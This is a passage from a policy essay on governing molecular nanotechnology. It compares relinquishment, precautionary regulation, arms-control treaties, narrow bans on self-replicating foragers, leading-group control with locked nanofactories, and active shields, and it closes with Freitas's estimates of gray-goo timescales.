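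The ETC Group and Joy would also have found it hard to work together. The secret patents and limits on information that Joy favored would leave dangerous knowledge with a few companies and governments, which is close to what the ETC Group was trying to prevent. The transparent public evaluations that the group wanted might spread the knowledge Joy hoped to contain.

### Two forms of the precautionary principle

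The ETC Group based its demand on the precautionary principle. It took this to mean that governments should act to prevent harm before scientists are certain of it, and that a technology's proponents bear the burden of proof. Treder (2003) argued in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* that people use the name for at least two different ideas.

The strict form of the precautionary principle requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk. Treder thought it would clearly prohibit any research that might lead to gray goo. But he objected that almost all research carries some risk, so the rule would stop nearly all science. It also ignores the risks of doing nothing. It would forbid a project that had a good chance of removing one great danger and a small chance of creating another.

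Under the active form of the precautionary principle, people should look for less risky alternatives, use them where they exist, and take responsibility for potential harm. Treder cited the Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. On this reading, people have to compare a moratorium with the other options. Treder listed three dangers of inaction on nanotechnology: that people would find no other solution to some pressing problems, that less responsible people would develop the technology, and that the world would not understand it well enough to cope with its misuse. His organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, therefore preferred a single development programme, with widespread but restricted use of the results.

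The strict form supports a moratorium directly. The first half of the ETC Group's definition resembles the Rio Declaration, but the second half, on the burden of proof, brings it closer to the strict form. How much closer depends on how much proof the group would demand. If developers had to show only that they had tested for foreseeable harms, the rule would be a demanding kind of regulation. If they had to show that molecular manufacturing could never do serious harm, nobody could meet the standard.

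Treder perhaps dismissed a moratorium too quickly by the standard of the active form, which he preferred. He argued that a permanent global prohibition was not feasible, but admitted that delaying the technology might be possible. Delay is one of the alternatives that people should consider under the active form, and it could be the least risky one if the leading countries delayed together and used the time to study the dangers. Two of his three dangers of inaction depend on responsible people either stopping while others continue or no longer studying the subject at all.

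### Greenpeace and the practical objection

Greenpeace and the report it commissioned took different positions. Arnall (2003), in *Future Technologies, Today's Choices*, surveyed nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and robotics for the Greenpeace Environmental Trust. As quoted by Semiconductor Digest, he found a moratorium imposed from outside "both impractical and probably damaging at present". He also warned the industry that it might in effect bring one on itself if it did not take public acceptance seriously, and called on it to pay for far more environmental research.

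Greenpeace UK nevertheless wanted a moratorium on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was clear evidence that it was safe. Its chief scientist, Douglas Parr, quoted in Reason, insisted that this was not a ban, since it would last only until scientists had characterised and understood the hazards. Laboratories could go on working with particles that they did not release, so the proposal was much narrower than the ETC Group's. Greenpeace worried that self-replicating machines might cause environmental problems in the longer term, but its moratorium did not cover research on them.

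According to Chemistry World, even this proposal won little support from industry when Greenpeace presented it at a European business congress in Munich the following year. One participant, Harry Heinzelmann, objected that nobody can prove that a risk doesn't exist. That would be a good reply to a demand for proof of safety, but Parr's condition was that scientists should understand the hazards, which they can do.

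### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had prompted Joy's essay, answered it before a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) argued that nanotechnology advances through small steps in hundreds of areas rather than as a single field, and that each step is harmless in itself. Giving it up would therefore mean giving up nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce. He added that a broad attempt to do so would drive the work underground, losing the benefits and making the dangers worse.

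Kurzweil's argument resembles Drexler's about the many routes to an assembler, but part of it depends on a much wider definition of nanotechnology. Kurzweil included anything whose key features measure less than about 100 nanometres. He calculated that electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, and concluded that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate, a part one micrometre across shrinks to about 32 nanometres in twenty years. The trend may show that nobody can give up small components without giving up modern electronics, but it doesn't show that the same is true of programmable machines that build with molecules and copy themselves.

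Kurzweil accepted some limits on the technology, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. He supported the rule in the Foresight Guidelines against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also favoured banning replicators that carry their own instructions, so that any replicator would have to obtain them from a secure central server. Research on everything else would continue.

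Joy had reason to find fine-grained relinquishment insufficient, because it would let general-purpose assemblers and the relevant knowledge spread, and anyone with both could build the forbidden machine. Kurzweil had reason to reply that holding back the knowledge itself means interfering with chemistry, biology and computing, and Joy never showed how to avoid this. They disagree partly about whether the danger begins with a particular kind of machine, as Kurzweil thinks, or with the general ability to make one, as Joy does.

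### The loss of medical benefits

Kurzweil also argued that we have a moral imperative to continue because so much suffering remains. Joy faced this objection at a San Francisco forum in February 2001, which Scheinin (2001) covered for the *Mercury News* in *Guiding Science*. The example was a child with an incurable cancer whom a new gene therapy might save. Joy answered that people do not have to fix this if the consequences for society are dire, and that he could imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group. He said people had walked out on him before for saying so.

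Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, said that experimental gene therapies were already showing they could cure disease, and asked whether people wanted to give up their understanding of the human genome because of a speculative theory. He added that the question concerned everyone's health, not individual health. Joy replied that the group may also benefit from not knowing everything. He could also point to a recent case in which Australian scientists trying to engineer a contraceptive vaccine for mice accidentally created a disease that killed the mice.

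Joy's answer is harsh but coherent. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the patients too, so a large enough risk outweighs even the loss of great medical benefits. But he had no estimate of the risk, and without one the same reasoning could justify giving up almost any research that someone can connect with a disaster.

The objection also has much more force against giving up genetics, which was Culver's field, than against giving up molecular manufacturing. Doctors were already testing gene therapies on patients. Kurzweil expected the great age of nanotechnology to be a couple of decades away, so its cures, like its disasters, were still predictions. If governments could have halted molecular manufacturing alone, no patient in 2001 would have lost a treatment. But Forrest's list of routes to it includes protein engineering and molecular biology, and a ban early enough to satisfy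 Joy would have restricted work in those fields too, causing real medical losses.

### How Joy's view moved

By October 2003 Joy had left Sun Microsystems. In *Joy After Sun*, an interview for *Fortune* (Joy and Schlender, 2003), he discussed the book he had been trying to expand the essay into. He had planned it as a warning, but he thought that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been a louder warning than any he could give. He no longer thought it was enough to say there was a problem, and wanted to propose something more practical. He said that people could not "let the future just happen anymore" and had to steer toward the less dangerous paths. This would mean managing markets, geopolitics and human behaviour, which he called "inconceivable things", and he admitted that he had no good answer.

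In the same interview he said that making harmful activities cost more was much better than prohibiting them. He was talking about regulation in general, after a question about the electricity grid, and his example was greenhouse gases, so the remark doesn't show that he had given up on relinquishment. He had already suggested pricing technological risk at the 2001 forum, alongside the oath and limits on free speech. Pricing might restrain a company but would do little to stop the lone attacker he had described in 2000.

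A clearer change appeared that December. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quotes him as saying, in a new *Wired* interview, that the technologies "won't stop themselves" and that people should do whatever they can to "give the good guys a head start". A head start is useful only if others will follow, so Joy seems by then to have expected someone to develop the technologies. The Foresight writer, whose institute had promoted molecular manufacturing from the beginning, said the proposal sounded right.

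Joy still favoured restriction. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, summarised Joy's message as a call to limit access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power. This had been part of his case since 2000, and such limits can be pursued without the universal agreement that full relinquishment would have needed.

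## The case for banning its most dangerous forms by treaty

Joy wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Several writers on arms control, and some engineers who hoped to build assemblers, preferred to let research continue but ban its worst results before anyone produced them. How well this works depends on whether the ban covers research, machines or products.

A ban on research, which Joy proposed, stops people from finding out how to build an assembler. A ban on machines permits the research but forbids a certain kind of device, such as one that can copy itself outdoors. A ban on products lets people own the machines but not make certain things with them, such as a pistol that a metal detector cannot find. Prevention relies on bans on machines and products, so it avoids two objections to relinquishment, the lack of a natural stopping place and the loss of medical benefits. But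 the knowledge Joy feared would exist, and many people would have it.

### Why deterrence might fail

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the military argument for limits in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate because neither side could expect to win a war, and that molecular manufacturing would end the stalemate.

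Gubrud borrowed two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by pulling ahead. A crisis is unstable if the side that moves first does better in the fighting that follows. He thought self-copying factories would make both arms races and crises much less stable.

Gubrud supposed that such machines might copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. A country that began its build-up one copying time after its rival would then have about half as many weapons, and one that began an hour late would be outnumbered sixteen to one. He thought that an advantage of only a few to one might assure the success of a surprise attack, so no government could safely wait while a hostile rival was building. The race would slow only when both sides ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours.

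By then an equally well-equipped latecomer would have largely caught up, but Gubrud expected the danger to continue. No border separates rival forces at sea or in orbit, so their machines would be mixed together in huge numbers. As the numbers grew, each machine would be closer to its nearest enemy, and an attack would take less time. Whoever struck everywhere at once would have an advantage, because the victim's orders to retaliate cannot travel faster than light. Tiny sensors spread through the oceans would also find missile submarines, whose ability to hide had made the Cold War more stable.

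Nuclear weapons might not keep the peace either. Self-copying machines could dig shelters for a whole population and build almost any number of interceptors, while insect-sized machines disabled the enemy's missiles. A government might then believe it could win a nuclear war, and its rivals might respond by building more warheads. The world had made about 125,000 since 1945, and Gubrud could easily imagine arsenals in the millions.

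Drexler also distrusted a balance of power, but he hoped that a leading force would get the world through the dangerous period. Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a large enough lead, because developing the technology a few years early would be very expensive and the industry would probably emerge in several countries at once. Governments would still fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead, and he considered this fear the most compelling reason to expect a race. He added that advanced artificial intelligence could cause much the same race even if nobody could build assemblers.

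Gubrud conceded that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons was easy to dismiss as unverifiable. But he thought the sheer mass of weapons threatened stability most, and that governments could monitor this. They would promise not to mass-produce arms or prepare facilities for doing so, and would let treaty partners inspect their territory. In the meantime, he wanted a treaty against testing or placing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted agreement on who owns the resources of space and the oceans before anyone could exploit them.

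A large arsenal is hard to hide, so the first half of the promise is reasonably easy to check. But Gubrud estimated that a build-up could take as little as a day, so a count of weapons shows only what a country has now. The second half therefore matters more, but it is much harder to define, because a factory that can quickly mass-produce solar panels is already prepared to mass-produce weapons. Gubrud expected early systems to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid, and large amounts of energy, so monitoring would probably be easier in the first years. He also admitted that governments might withdraw from a weak agreement in a serious crisis, when they would need it most.

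### Howard's inner space treaty

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from outer space. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002), who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, suggested a similar treaty for "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. He argued that governments must first decide whether to regulate the technology or abolish it, because a treaty could do either but not both. He sketched a draft treaty for each approach.

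Version A copies the Outer Space Treaty almost article by article. States would use nanotechnology only for peaceful purposes and would not develop, test or deploy any nanotechnological weapon. They would authorise and supervise the companies working in their territory, and would be liable for damage those companies caused abroad. Each state would let the others inspect its facilities after reasonable advance notice.

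Version B would prohibit nanotechnology altogether. It would set up an Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology, with a global verification system and the power to refer offenders to the UN Security Council. It would also allow challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another. This is avoidance rather than prevention. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, a brief notice of Howard's article, objected that it would halt nearly all scientific and technological advance. The objection is fair, because Howard defined nanotechnology as work on anything smaller than 100 nanometres, which includes much of modern chemistry and electronics.

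The inspection rules for the two versions seem to be reversed. Under a total ban, inspectors only have to find out whether a laboratory is doing nanotechnology. Under Version A they have to find out why, which requires closer and less predictable visits, yet Version A is the one that gives advance notice. An operator can delete a factory's program in a second, before inspectors arrive, whereas a base on the Moon will still be there. Howard knew that the Outer Space Treaty was an inadequate model in some respects, and suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

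He also asked who would draw the line between defensive and offensive uses, but did not answer. He gave the example of uniforms that would block biological weapons and help to heal their wearers, which the US Army had just given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million to develop. Such uniforms would protect soldiers, but an army that has them may also be more willing to fight where biological weapons are in use.

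Howard meant the drafts to start a discussion. Gsponer (2002), in *From the Lab to the Battlefield*, supported Howard's call and drew attention to the role of nanotechnology in new kinds of nuclear weapon. Howard pointed out that new weapons of mass destruction had been on the list of possible topics for the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva since 1978. The Conference had never taken up the topic, and he thought the body was too deadlocked to begin.

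### Altmann's tests for a future weapon

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann worked out what such an agreement might forbid. His article *Military Uses of Nanotechnology* (2004) warned of specific military dangers that would need special analysis to contain, and *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) described a method for such analysis. Preventive arms control tries to reach agreement before governments deploy a weapon. The idea dates from the Cold War, when hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missiles with several warheads made the world less stable, and governments found it very difficult to agree on reductions after deploying them.

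Researchers first study the technology, then study how armed forces would use it. They judge the results by a set of criteria, and finally devise limits and ways of checking them. There are ten criteria in three groups:

- Law: whether the weapon would endanger arms-control treaties, break the laws of war or be useful for mass destruction.
- Stability: whether it would make surprise attack more tempting, start an arms race or spread to other countries and groups.
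- Society: whether it would harm people, the environment, political life or basic services, mainly in peacetime.

A tiny armed robot does badly on nearly all of these criteria. It could do the work of a land mine but fall outside the treaty against mines, because it moves. Before a war, a state could hide such robots in a rival's command posts, ready to strike. A murderer could send one under a bedroom door. A sensor that detects biological weapons does much better, since it could protect people and help inspectors.

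Altmann found a motive for an arms race in nearly every military use of nanotechnology, so that criterion alone does little to narrow down what to ban. He also weighed civilian benefits and considered whether inspectors could verify a limit. Small guidance systems, for example, might make surprise attacks easier, but inspectors cannot see them inside a weapon, so he recommended limiting the weapons that contain them.

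His recommendations cover seven areas, and apply mostly to devices that he expected within ten or twenty years, well short of a general-purpose assembler.

| Area | Proposed limit | Exceptions and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | No self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | Important civilian uses |
| Conventional weapons | No firearms or ammunition without metal; no missiles smaller than 20 to 50 cm | Fireworks; rockets that carry a line to a stranded ship |
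| Body implants | Ten-year moratorium on implants without a direct medical purpose | Governments could extend it |
| Armed vehicles without a crew | Complete ban, with limits on the number of unarmed ones | If the ban fails, a human must decide when to fire |
| Small robots | No mobile robots smaller than 20 to 50 cm, civilian or military | Surgery, narrow pipes, wrecked buildings, other planets |
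| Space | No space weapons | Small satellites, with notification and inspection |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Apply the existing conventions to artificial agents that act inside the body | None |

Altmann based his limits on features that an inspector can see from outside, such as size and whether a device moves. His limit on small robots applies whatever their software, and even if they carry no weapon. Inspectors would visit military bases, training grounds, laboratories and factories, and mostly look at the equipment, using microscopes for the smallest devices. They could also enter biological laboratories to check that nobody was turning insects into robots. He wanted to ban all armed vehicles without a crew, including remotely controlled ones, because an army could secretly convert these to run by themselves. His fallback rule was that a human must decide when to fire. He admitted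 that inspectors could not check this, but accepted it as a rule of conduct, which, like most of the laws of war, people can apply only after the event.

Simple rules like these are relatively easy to check, but they forbid many harmless things. Toy makers could not sell a life-sized robot mouse, and the palm-sized camera drones now on sale would be illegal. Altmann thought that larger machines could do most of the useful work, and in 2005 few people would have missed the smaller ones. The timing of a ban therefore matters. When he wrote, the United States could already mount missiles on its Predator drones and would have had to give up that capability. Many countries have since acquired armed drones and would have to give them up under a ban today.

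Altmann also answered Drexler's worry that a democracy that slows down will lose its lead. He estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He argued that it could therefore hold back from the most dangerous applications for a considerable time without facing a threat from others, and use that time to negotiate a binding treaty. This argument is persuasive while the lead is long and the weapons are years away, but it would be much less so if a rival were close to building an assembler and a day's delay could be fatal.

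### The engineers' narrower ban

Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted to forbid much less. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) analysed how quickly replicators could consume the living world. He then called for an immediate international moratorium on "artificial life" experiments in nonbiological hardware, which he defined as experiments with autonomous foraging replicators.

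The definition of a forager is narrow enough to exclude nanofactories, because someone has to supply their feedstock. Freitas would also have allowed computer simulations, which he thought essential for preparing defences. He exempted purely biological experiments because American guidelines on genetic research, which other countries tacitly followed, already covered them. He also exempted designs he called inherently safe, such as the "broadcast architecture", in which replicators lack complete instructions and depend on a signal from outside. Kurzweil's proposal for a secure central server is similar.

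Freitas did not expect the moratorium to be sufficient, so he combined it with surveillance and research on defences. He calculated that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Such machines could consume the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours, but they would give off so much heat that satellites could detect them immediately. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about twenty months to consume it. Even slower ones would take many years, but people would have to sample soil, air and water to find them. If he was right, governments could survive a violation of the ban as long as they had prepared defences and kept watch. Joy, by contrast, thought a defence would have to be perfect.

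Some enthusiasts thought Freitas should have kept quiet. In May 2000 a mailing-list contributor asked, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, why Freitas was drawing attention to the field and risking a ban on all nanotechnology. The fear was not absurd, since the ETC Group called for a much wider halt less than three years later, though its reasons had little to do with foraging replicators.

Freitas continued to oppose a general ban. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Merkle argued that attempts to block research on molecular manufacturing would fail, and would mainly slow down the responsible groups developing defences. A ban on foraging replicators alone does not slow those groups down. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler also called for a ban on these replicators, which nanofactories do not need.

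Freitas compared the problem with drugs, explosives and aircraft, which society neither bans completely nor permits completely. A doctor may prescribe morphine but a dealer may not sell it, a quarry may use dynamite under licence but nobody may post it, and a private pilot may fly a light aircraft but not a loaded bomber. The comparison shows that lawmakers routinely distinguish between the forms of a technology without stopping the science behind it.

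It is less reassuring about enforcement. Illegal drugs are on sale in most cities, and society survives because each sale harms only a few people. A single foraging replicator could cause a catastrophe if nobody noticed it in time. Bombers are easier to control, but mainly because building one takes a large industry, which molecular manufacturing would make unnecessary.

The engineers' ban also does not address most of Gubrud's problem, because it deals only with gray goo, whether accidental or deliberate. An army could fight a war without foraging replicators by using permitted factories to make enormous numbers of missiles and drones that do not copy themselves.

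### One factory, many products

A general-purpose factory makes whatever its program specifies, so it could produce surgical instruments in the morning and weapons in the afternoon without any change to its hardware. Inspectors could therefore find only ordinary appliances in a country that was able to arm itself within hours. At the rate Drexler estimated, a million ten-kilogram nanofactories in homes and workshops could make 10,000 tonnes of weapons in a few hours, given the designs and feedstock.

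A ban on machines might not avoid this problem. Reprogramming a nanofactory doesn't turn it into a foraging replicator, but the factory might be able to build one. If so, the forbidden machine would be just another product, and the engineers' ban would have the same weakness as Altmann's ban on pistols without metal. The ban would work best before general-purpose factories became common, while building a replicator still took the long, deliberate effort Freitas expected.

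Altmann wanted most of his bans to start at the development stage, which partly answers the difficulty. Besides manufacturing weapons, armies have to design and test them and train soldiers to use them, and inspectors can visit the places where they do so. This would help less with weapons that need no soldiers. Gubrud expected untested, secret and even "virtual" arsenals. "Virtual" presumably means that a country keeps designs ready but has not yet built the weapons. Altmann noticed a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where very detailed computer models might give a government enough confidence to deploy a new warhead without testing it.

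In his 2006 book, *Military Nanotechnology*, Altmann also argued that no treaty needs perfect verification. The proper test is whether undetected cheating would be more dangerous than having no limits at all. Most of his proposals pass this test easily. A few hidden metal-free pistols, for example, would be a matter for the police rather than the military. The test is harder to apply to a secret start on an exponential build-up of arms, where a single violation could decide a war. Altmann recognised that molecular manufacturing would be a special case, because nearly unlimited production of arms at little cost would contradict the idea of limiting their numbers.

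Altmann thought that controlling such small and widespread technologies would eventually require inspections as thorough as those citizens already accept for workplace safety or company accounts. Armed forces would resist because they depend on secrecy. He concluded that countries might have to rely less on their own armies and move toward an international monopoly of legitimate force. Gubrud similarly thought that the only lasting solution was a single system of international security, though he did not want a world government. Both may be right, but a treaty that depends on such changes could come too late to prevent the first arms race.

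Freitas's broadcast architecture is one possible technical answer. If every factory needed outside instructions for each product, whoever ran the source of those instructions could withhold the forbidden designs, and inspectors would have much less to watch. But someone would have to decide which designs to withhold, run the source, and stop others from building factories that work without it. Anyone who did all this would have much of the power that Drexler intended for the leading force.

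## The case for keeping it under a leading group's control

Drexler expected some group to control the technology for a time, regardless of any treaties, but policy could still influence who led and how they used their advantage. The case for control is that a responsible leader could share most of the benefits and use the time to build defences that would protect people after its monopoly ended.

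### A lead that does not frighten rivals

A group strong enough to protect the world could also take it over. Drexler hoped to reassure rivals partly through the design of the institutions in charge. They would need checks and balances, public scrutiny of their purposes and methods, and objectives that changed slowly enough that even opponents might have some confidence in them. He thought the problem already existed, since democratic governments could destroy continents and imprison or kill their own citizens. People lived with this, he argued, because those governments were fairly tame and stable.

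He also argued that fallible people can do dangerous work reliably if their organisations have enough redundancy. His examples were the Moon missions, which had no deaths in space, and nuclear weapons, which had never gone off by accident. But careful experts can still be badly wrong. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo. The scientists predicted a six-megaton explosion and got fifteen megatons, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

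The closest precedent for a leading force is probably the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. According to Bostrom, spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer its rival, which is mildly encouraging about a leader's intentions, but the arms race that followed is less encouraging. Drexler would have wanted the defences finished before the monopoly ended.

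Rivals might not wait that long. *Unbounding the Future* presents a Foresight Institute scenario in which allied countries drift into an arms race and secrecy hardly delays the spread of the basic technology. Once one country shows that it works, even the most short-sighted funding agencies elsewhere pay for their own projects. Military programmes follow, quietly aiming to strike first, and the technology emerges as weapons instead of medicine.

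The danger of a first strike on the leader is probably greatest shortly before its advantage becomes decisive. A rival with nuclear missiles may still hope to succeed then, but once the leader is much stronger, the rival would have inferior weapons and little to gain from attacking. During this period the leader most needs to be trusted, but it also has the strongest reasons to hide its progress.

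### Secrecy by law

A government could try to protect its lead by classifying the research. Reynolds, who opposed this, described how it might work. The government could fund enough secret research to draw specialists into military work, or pass a law to make private research cumbersome. It could also use export controls, contracts and informal pressure to hold back civilian work, as American officials had done with encryption.

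The model for such a law is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone discovers it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Reynolds repeats two stories about the results. In the first, a small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that it contained a highly classified idea for producing fissionable material. The law barred the company's staff from their own invention until investigators had cleared them. In the second, a scientist who had left the nuclear programme wrote to ask the Atomic Energy Commission for an approved safe in 1953, because he had been doing weapons calculations in his own laboratory and thought they should be secret. He had broken the law by producing them without a clearance, and officials considered him impossible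 to clear.

Reynolds understood why governments might want such a rule anyway. Steamships, repeating firearms and high explosives had given the Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy in the nineteenth century, and molecular manufacturing might do the same for its owner in the twenty-first. But he expected classification to work worse than it had for nuclear weapons, because the knowledge was more widespread and laboratories often built their own scanning microscopes, one of the field's main tools.

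Some military men agreed. Reynolds quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who told a Foresight conference in 1995 that he kept imagining "five smart guys from Somalia" or another poor country who saw a chance to turn the world upside down. Jeremiah feared that uninformed policymakers would hold back commercial development while people beyond their reach gained an advantage that nobody could reverse. Five people would struggle to build the first assembler if, as Drexler thought, that would take a large staff many years. They could more plausibly copy it soon afterward, and secrecy might slow them down.

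Reynolds also gave a historical example, which Freitas (2006) quotes in *Molecular Manufacturing*. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds wrote that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way round. The example is weaker than it looks because nearly seventy years passed between the law and the missiles. The German army also developed them in secret, so the case also shows that a classified programme can take the lead.

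Reynolds's arguments about the home country are stronger. Civilian products usually draw on more experience, so a purely military technology would probably be less reliable and more dangerous. The military would also control any cures that came out of the research, and could offer its political supporters secret treatments for cancer or old age. Even rumours of this might damage a democracy. Reynolds nevertheless thought classification less risky than a ban, because a country with a secret programme might fall behind a hostile state but would not be helpless against it, as it would be with no programme.

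### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

Drexler wanted some secrecy too, but he relied more on giving the technology away in a form that people could not easily misuse. His limited assemblers would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. They would give other people less reason to steal an unrestricted assembler and ease the moral pressure on the leading force to release one.

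Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely. For them Drexler designed a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, which plugs into a computer. The user moves a simulated assembler arm with a joystick, and a tiny computer inside directs a real arm to move real molecules in the same way. The real arm works at the centre of a ball made of the following layers, from the outside in:

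- sensors that detect any attempt to remove or puncture them
- a thick shell of diamond composite, with its outer part stretched and its inner part compressed
- thermal insulation
- a shell the size of a peppercorn, made of blocks of metal and oxidiser with electrical igniters
- a smaller shell of composite
- a second layer of sensors
- the workspace, which is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers

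If either layer of sensors detects a breach, the metal and oxidiser burn in a fraction of a second, producing a gas almost as hot as the surface of the Sun. The gas destroys everything in the workspace while the diamond shell contains the pressure. Drexler wrote that the contents would be about a millionth the size of the protective layers. This is about right if the ball is a centimetre across and the workspace a tenth of a millimetre, since the ratio of their volumes is 100^3, or a million.

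The Foresight Institute's later version, also in *Unbounding the Future*, moves the laboratory out of the user's reach. A researcher in Texas could remotely run experiments in a laboratory in Maine. The laboratory would keep the results confidential but answer to regulators for ensuring that only information got out.

The laboratory is designed to let information out, which is also its main weakness. Drexler wanted people to build and test even voracious replicators inside it so that they could learn how to stop them. Anyone who did this would leave with a tested design and would need only one unrestricted assembler to use it. Drexler's safeguard was a public safety review before limited assemblers could make a new product, but such a review cannot govern an assembler that somebody has stolen or built independently. Joy thought the knowledge itself was the danger, so he would have objected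 that these laboratories produce it efficiently.

Drexler's plan to destroy the records of the first assemblers would work better if the leading force had divided the project so that nobody knew more than a small part. He thought that losing the records would do little harm, because the protein machines that built those assemblers would quickly become obsolete. But destroying the records does not hide that somebody has succeeded, so rivals could still conclude that the effort is worth making.

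### The nanofactory that asks permission

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, designed a similar system around the nanofactory. They thought earlier discussions had confused control of the factories with control of the products. If a factory can make only approved products, anybody can safely own one. It can even safely copy itself, because the copies will have the same restrictions.

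Designers would assemble products from blocks about a thousand atoms on a side, or a billion atoms each. Such a block could hold a tiny motor or computer, but it is too big to handle individual molecules, so nobody could combine the standard blocks into a new nanofactory. Software would check each design for properties such as stored energy, strength and computing power, and officials would examine the riskier designs. Approved designs would go into a central library with a cryptographic signature and any conditions on their use. For example, only a doctor might be able to order certain medical tools.

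The factory would contact the library before each job and would make nothing without a valid signature. It would also report its condition continuously, so the police would know at once if someone tried to open it. If it lost its connection, it would disable itself permanently. The central authority could also switch off every factory of a given model after discovering a flaw in that model.

Phoenix and Treder wanted these factories to be widely available soon after the first one was built. They argued that withholding them would create a black market, and that a second, independent project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. This is a good reason for a leading group to share access widely, although sharing does not help with a government that wants the technology for weapons.

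The plan also requires a nearly perfect lock. Phoenix and Treder thought the control system could be "virtually unbreakable", but they recognised that anyone who broke it once could build an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. According to a figure they took from *Nanosystems*, a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. At that rate, one unlocked machine could become about a million in twenty hours, given enough feedstock, power and space. As evidence that the methods worked, they pointed to smart cards, digital phones and upcoming copyright protection systems. This evidence is not very reassuring, since programmers had already broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999.

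If the lock held, the central authority would be extremely powerful. A country that got most of its goods from nanofactories would depend on an authority that could switch them all off, and whoever took control of the library could approve weapons for themselves. Phoenix and Treder left the question of who should administer the system, nationally or internationally, for later papers.

In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which Freitas quotes at length, that factories could increase their output exponentially without containing any part that could move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gray goo would have to be able to travel, protect itself from the environment, carry its own instructions, digest whatever it found and build copies of itself, all in one small package.

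This seems a convincing answer to the fear of an accident, but Phoenix and Drexler did not offer it as a way to prevent war. They thought weapons would be easier to build than gray goo and more attractive to investors, and that people should consider the danger mainly in terms of military competition and arms control.

### Active shields

Since locks and secrecy would eventually fail, Drexler wanted the leading force to use the delay they provided to build active shields. He imagined these as tiny machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells, finding and destroying dangerous replicators. To develop them, engineers and hobbyists would compete in sealed laboratories, some designing threats and others defences. The best shields would then go through trials in Earthlike environments in space.

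Drexler could not describe a working shield, but he saw good reasons to expect that one was possible. Living things have defended themselves against invading replicators for a billion years. Defenders also have prepared positions, local knowledge and large reserves, while an invader starts with very little. He admitted that such defences often fail. A species can survive an epidemic that kills a third of its members, but recovery may be impossible if a shield against gray goo fails even once.

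His argument also assumes that the shield faces a weak enemy. He expected the leading force to prevent an open arms race between two powers with assemblers, so that the shield would face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory. He did not claim to know who would win such a race. The shield is much more plausible if the leader has already disarmed its rivals, or at least stopped them from catching up.

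Drexler proposed a way to defend against another state without threatening it, using the example of a shield against nuclear missiles. The system would fire automatically, and only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side launched them. No general could use it to attack or to blockade space. Other countries could inspect the key designs and components to learn what the system does without learning how to make it.

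Such a shield might be safe once it was working, but the construction period is more worrying, because a government building a neutral shield could also be building a one-sided one. A rival that relied on its missiles would have to trust the inspections.

### How much warning there would be

Freitas examined whether a defence against replicators would have time to act. All life on Earth has a mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, 23 per cent of which is carbon, so replicators made mostly of carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms. His smallest replicator has a mass of 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms, so a population that started with one would have to double about 109 times to reach that total. This would take roughly three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

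Wind speed is one of two physical limits that slow the process. Replicators drifting on the wind at about ten metres per second would need about a month to cover the planet from a single site. An attacker could cut this to forty minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that the replicators would give off 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. From this he estimated that the last doubling, in which they consume the second half of the biosphere, would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. In his simplified model, a planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10^16 more watts into space. Dividing the energy by this power gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, which is how he arrived at about twenty months.

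Faster replicators would make the planet hotter. Completing the last doubling in twelve days would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Completing it in 1,000 seconds would heat the surface to about 1,700°C, and the plants the replicators were supposed to eat would burn first. The three-hour figure is therefore impossible for machines of this kind. In one of Freitas's examples, heat starts to slow the replicators when they have consumed only 0.001 per cent of the biosphere, and defenders then have about seven months to respond.

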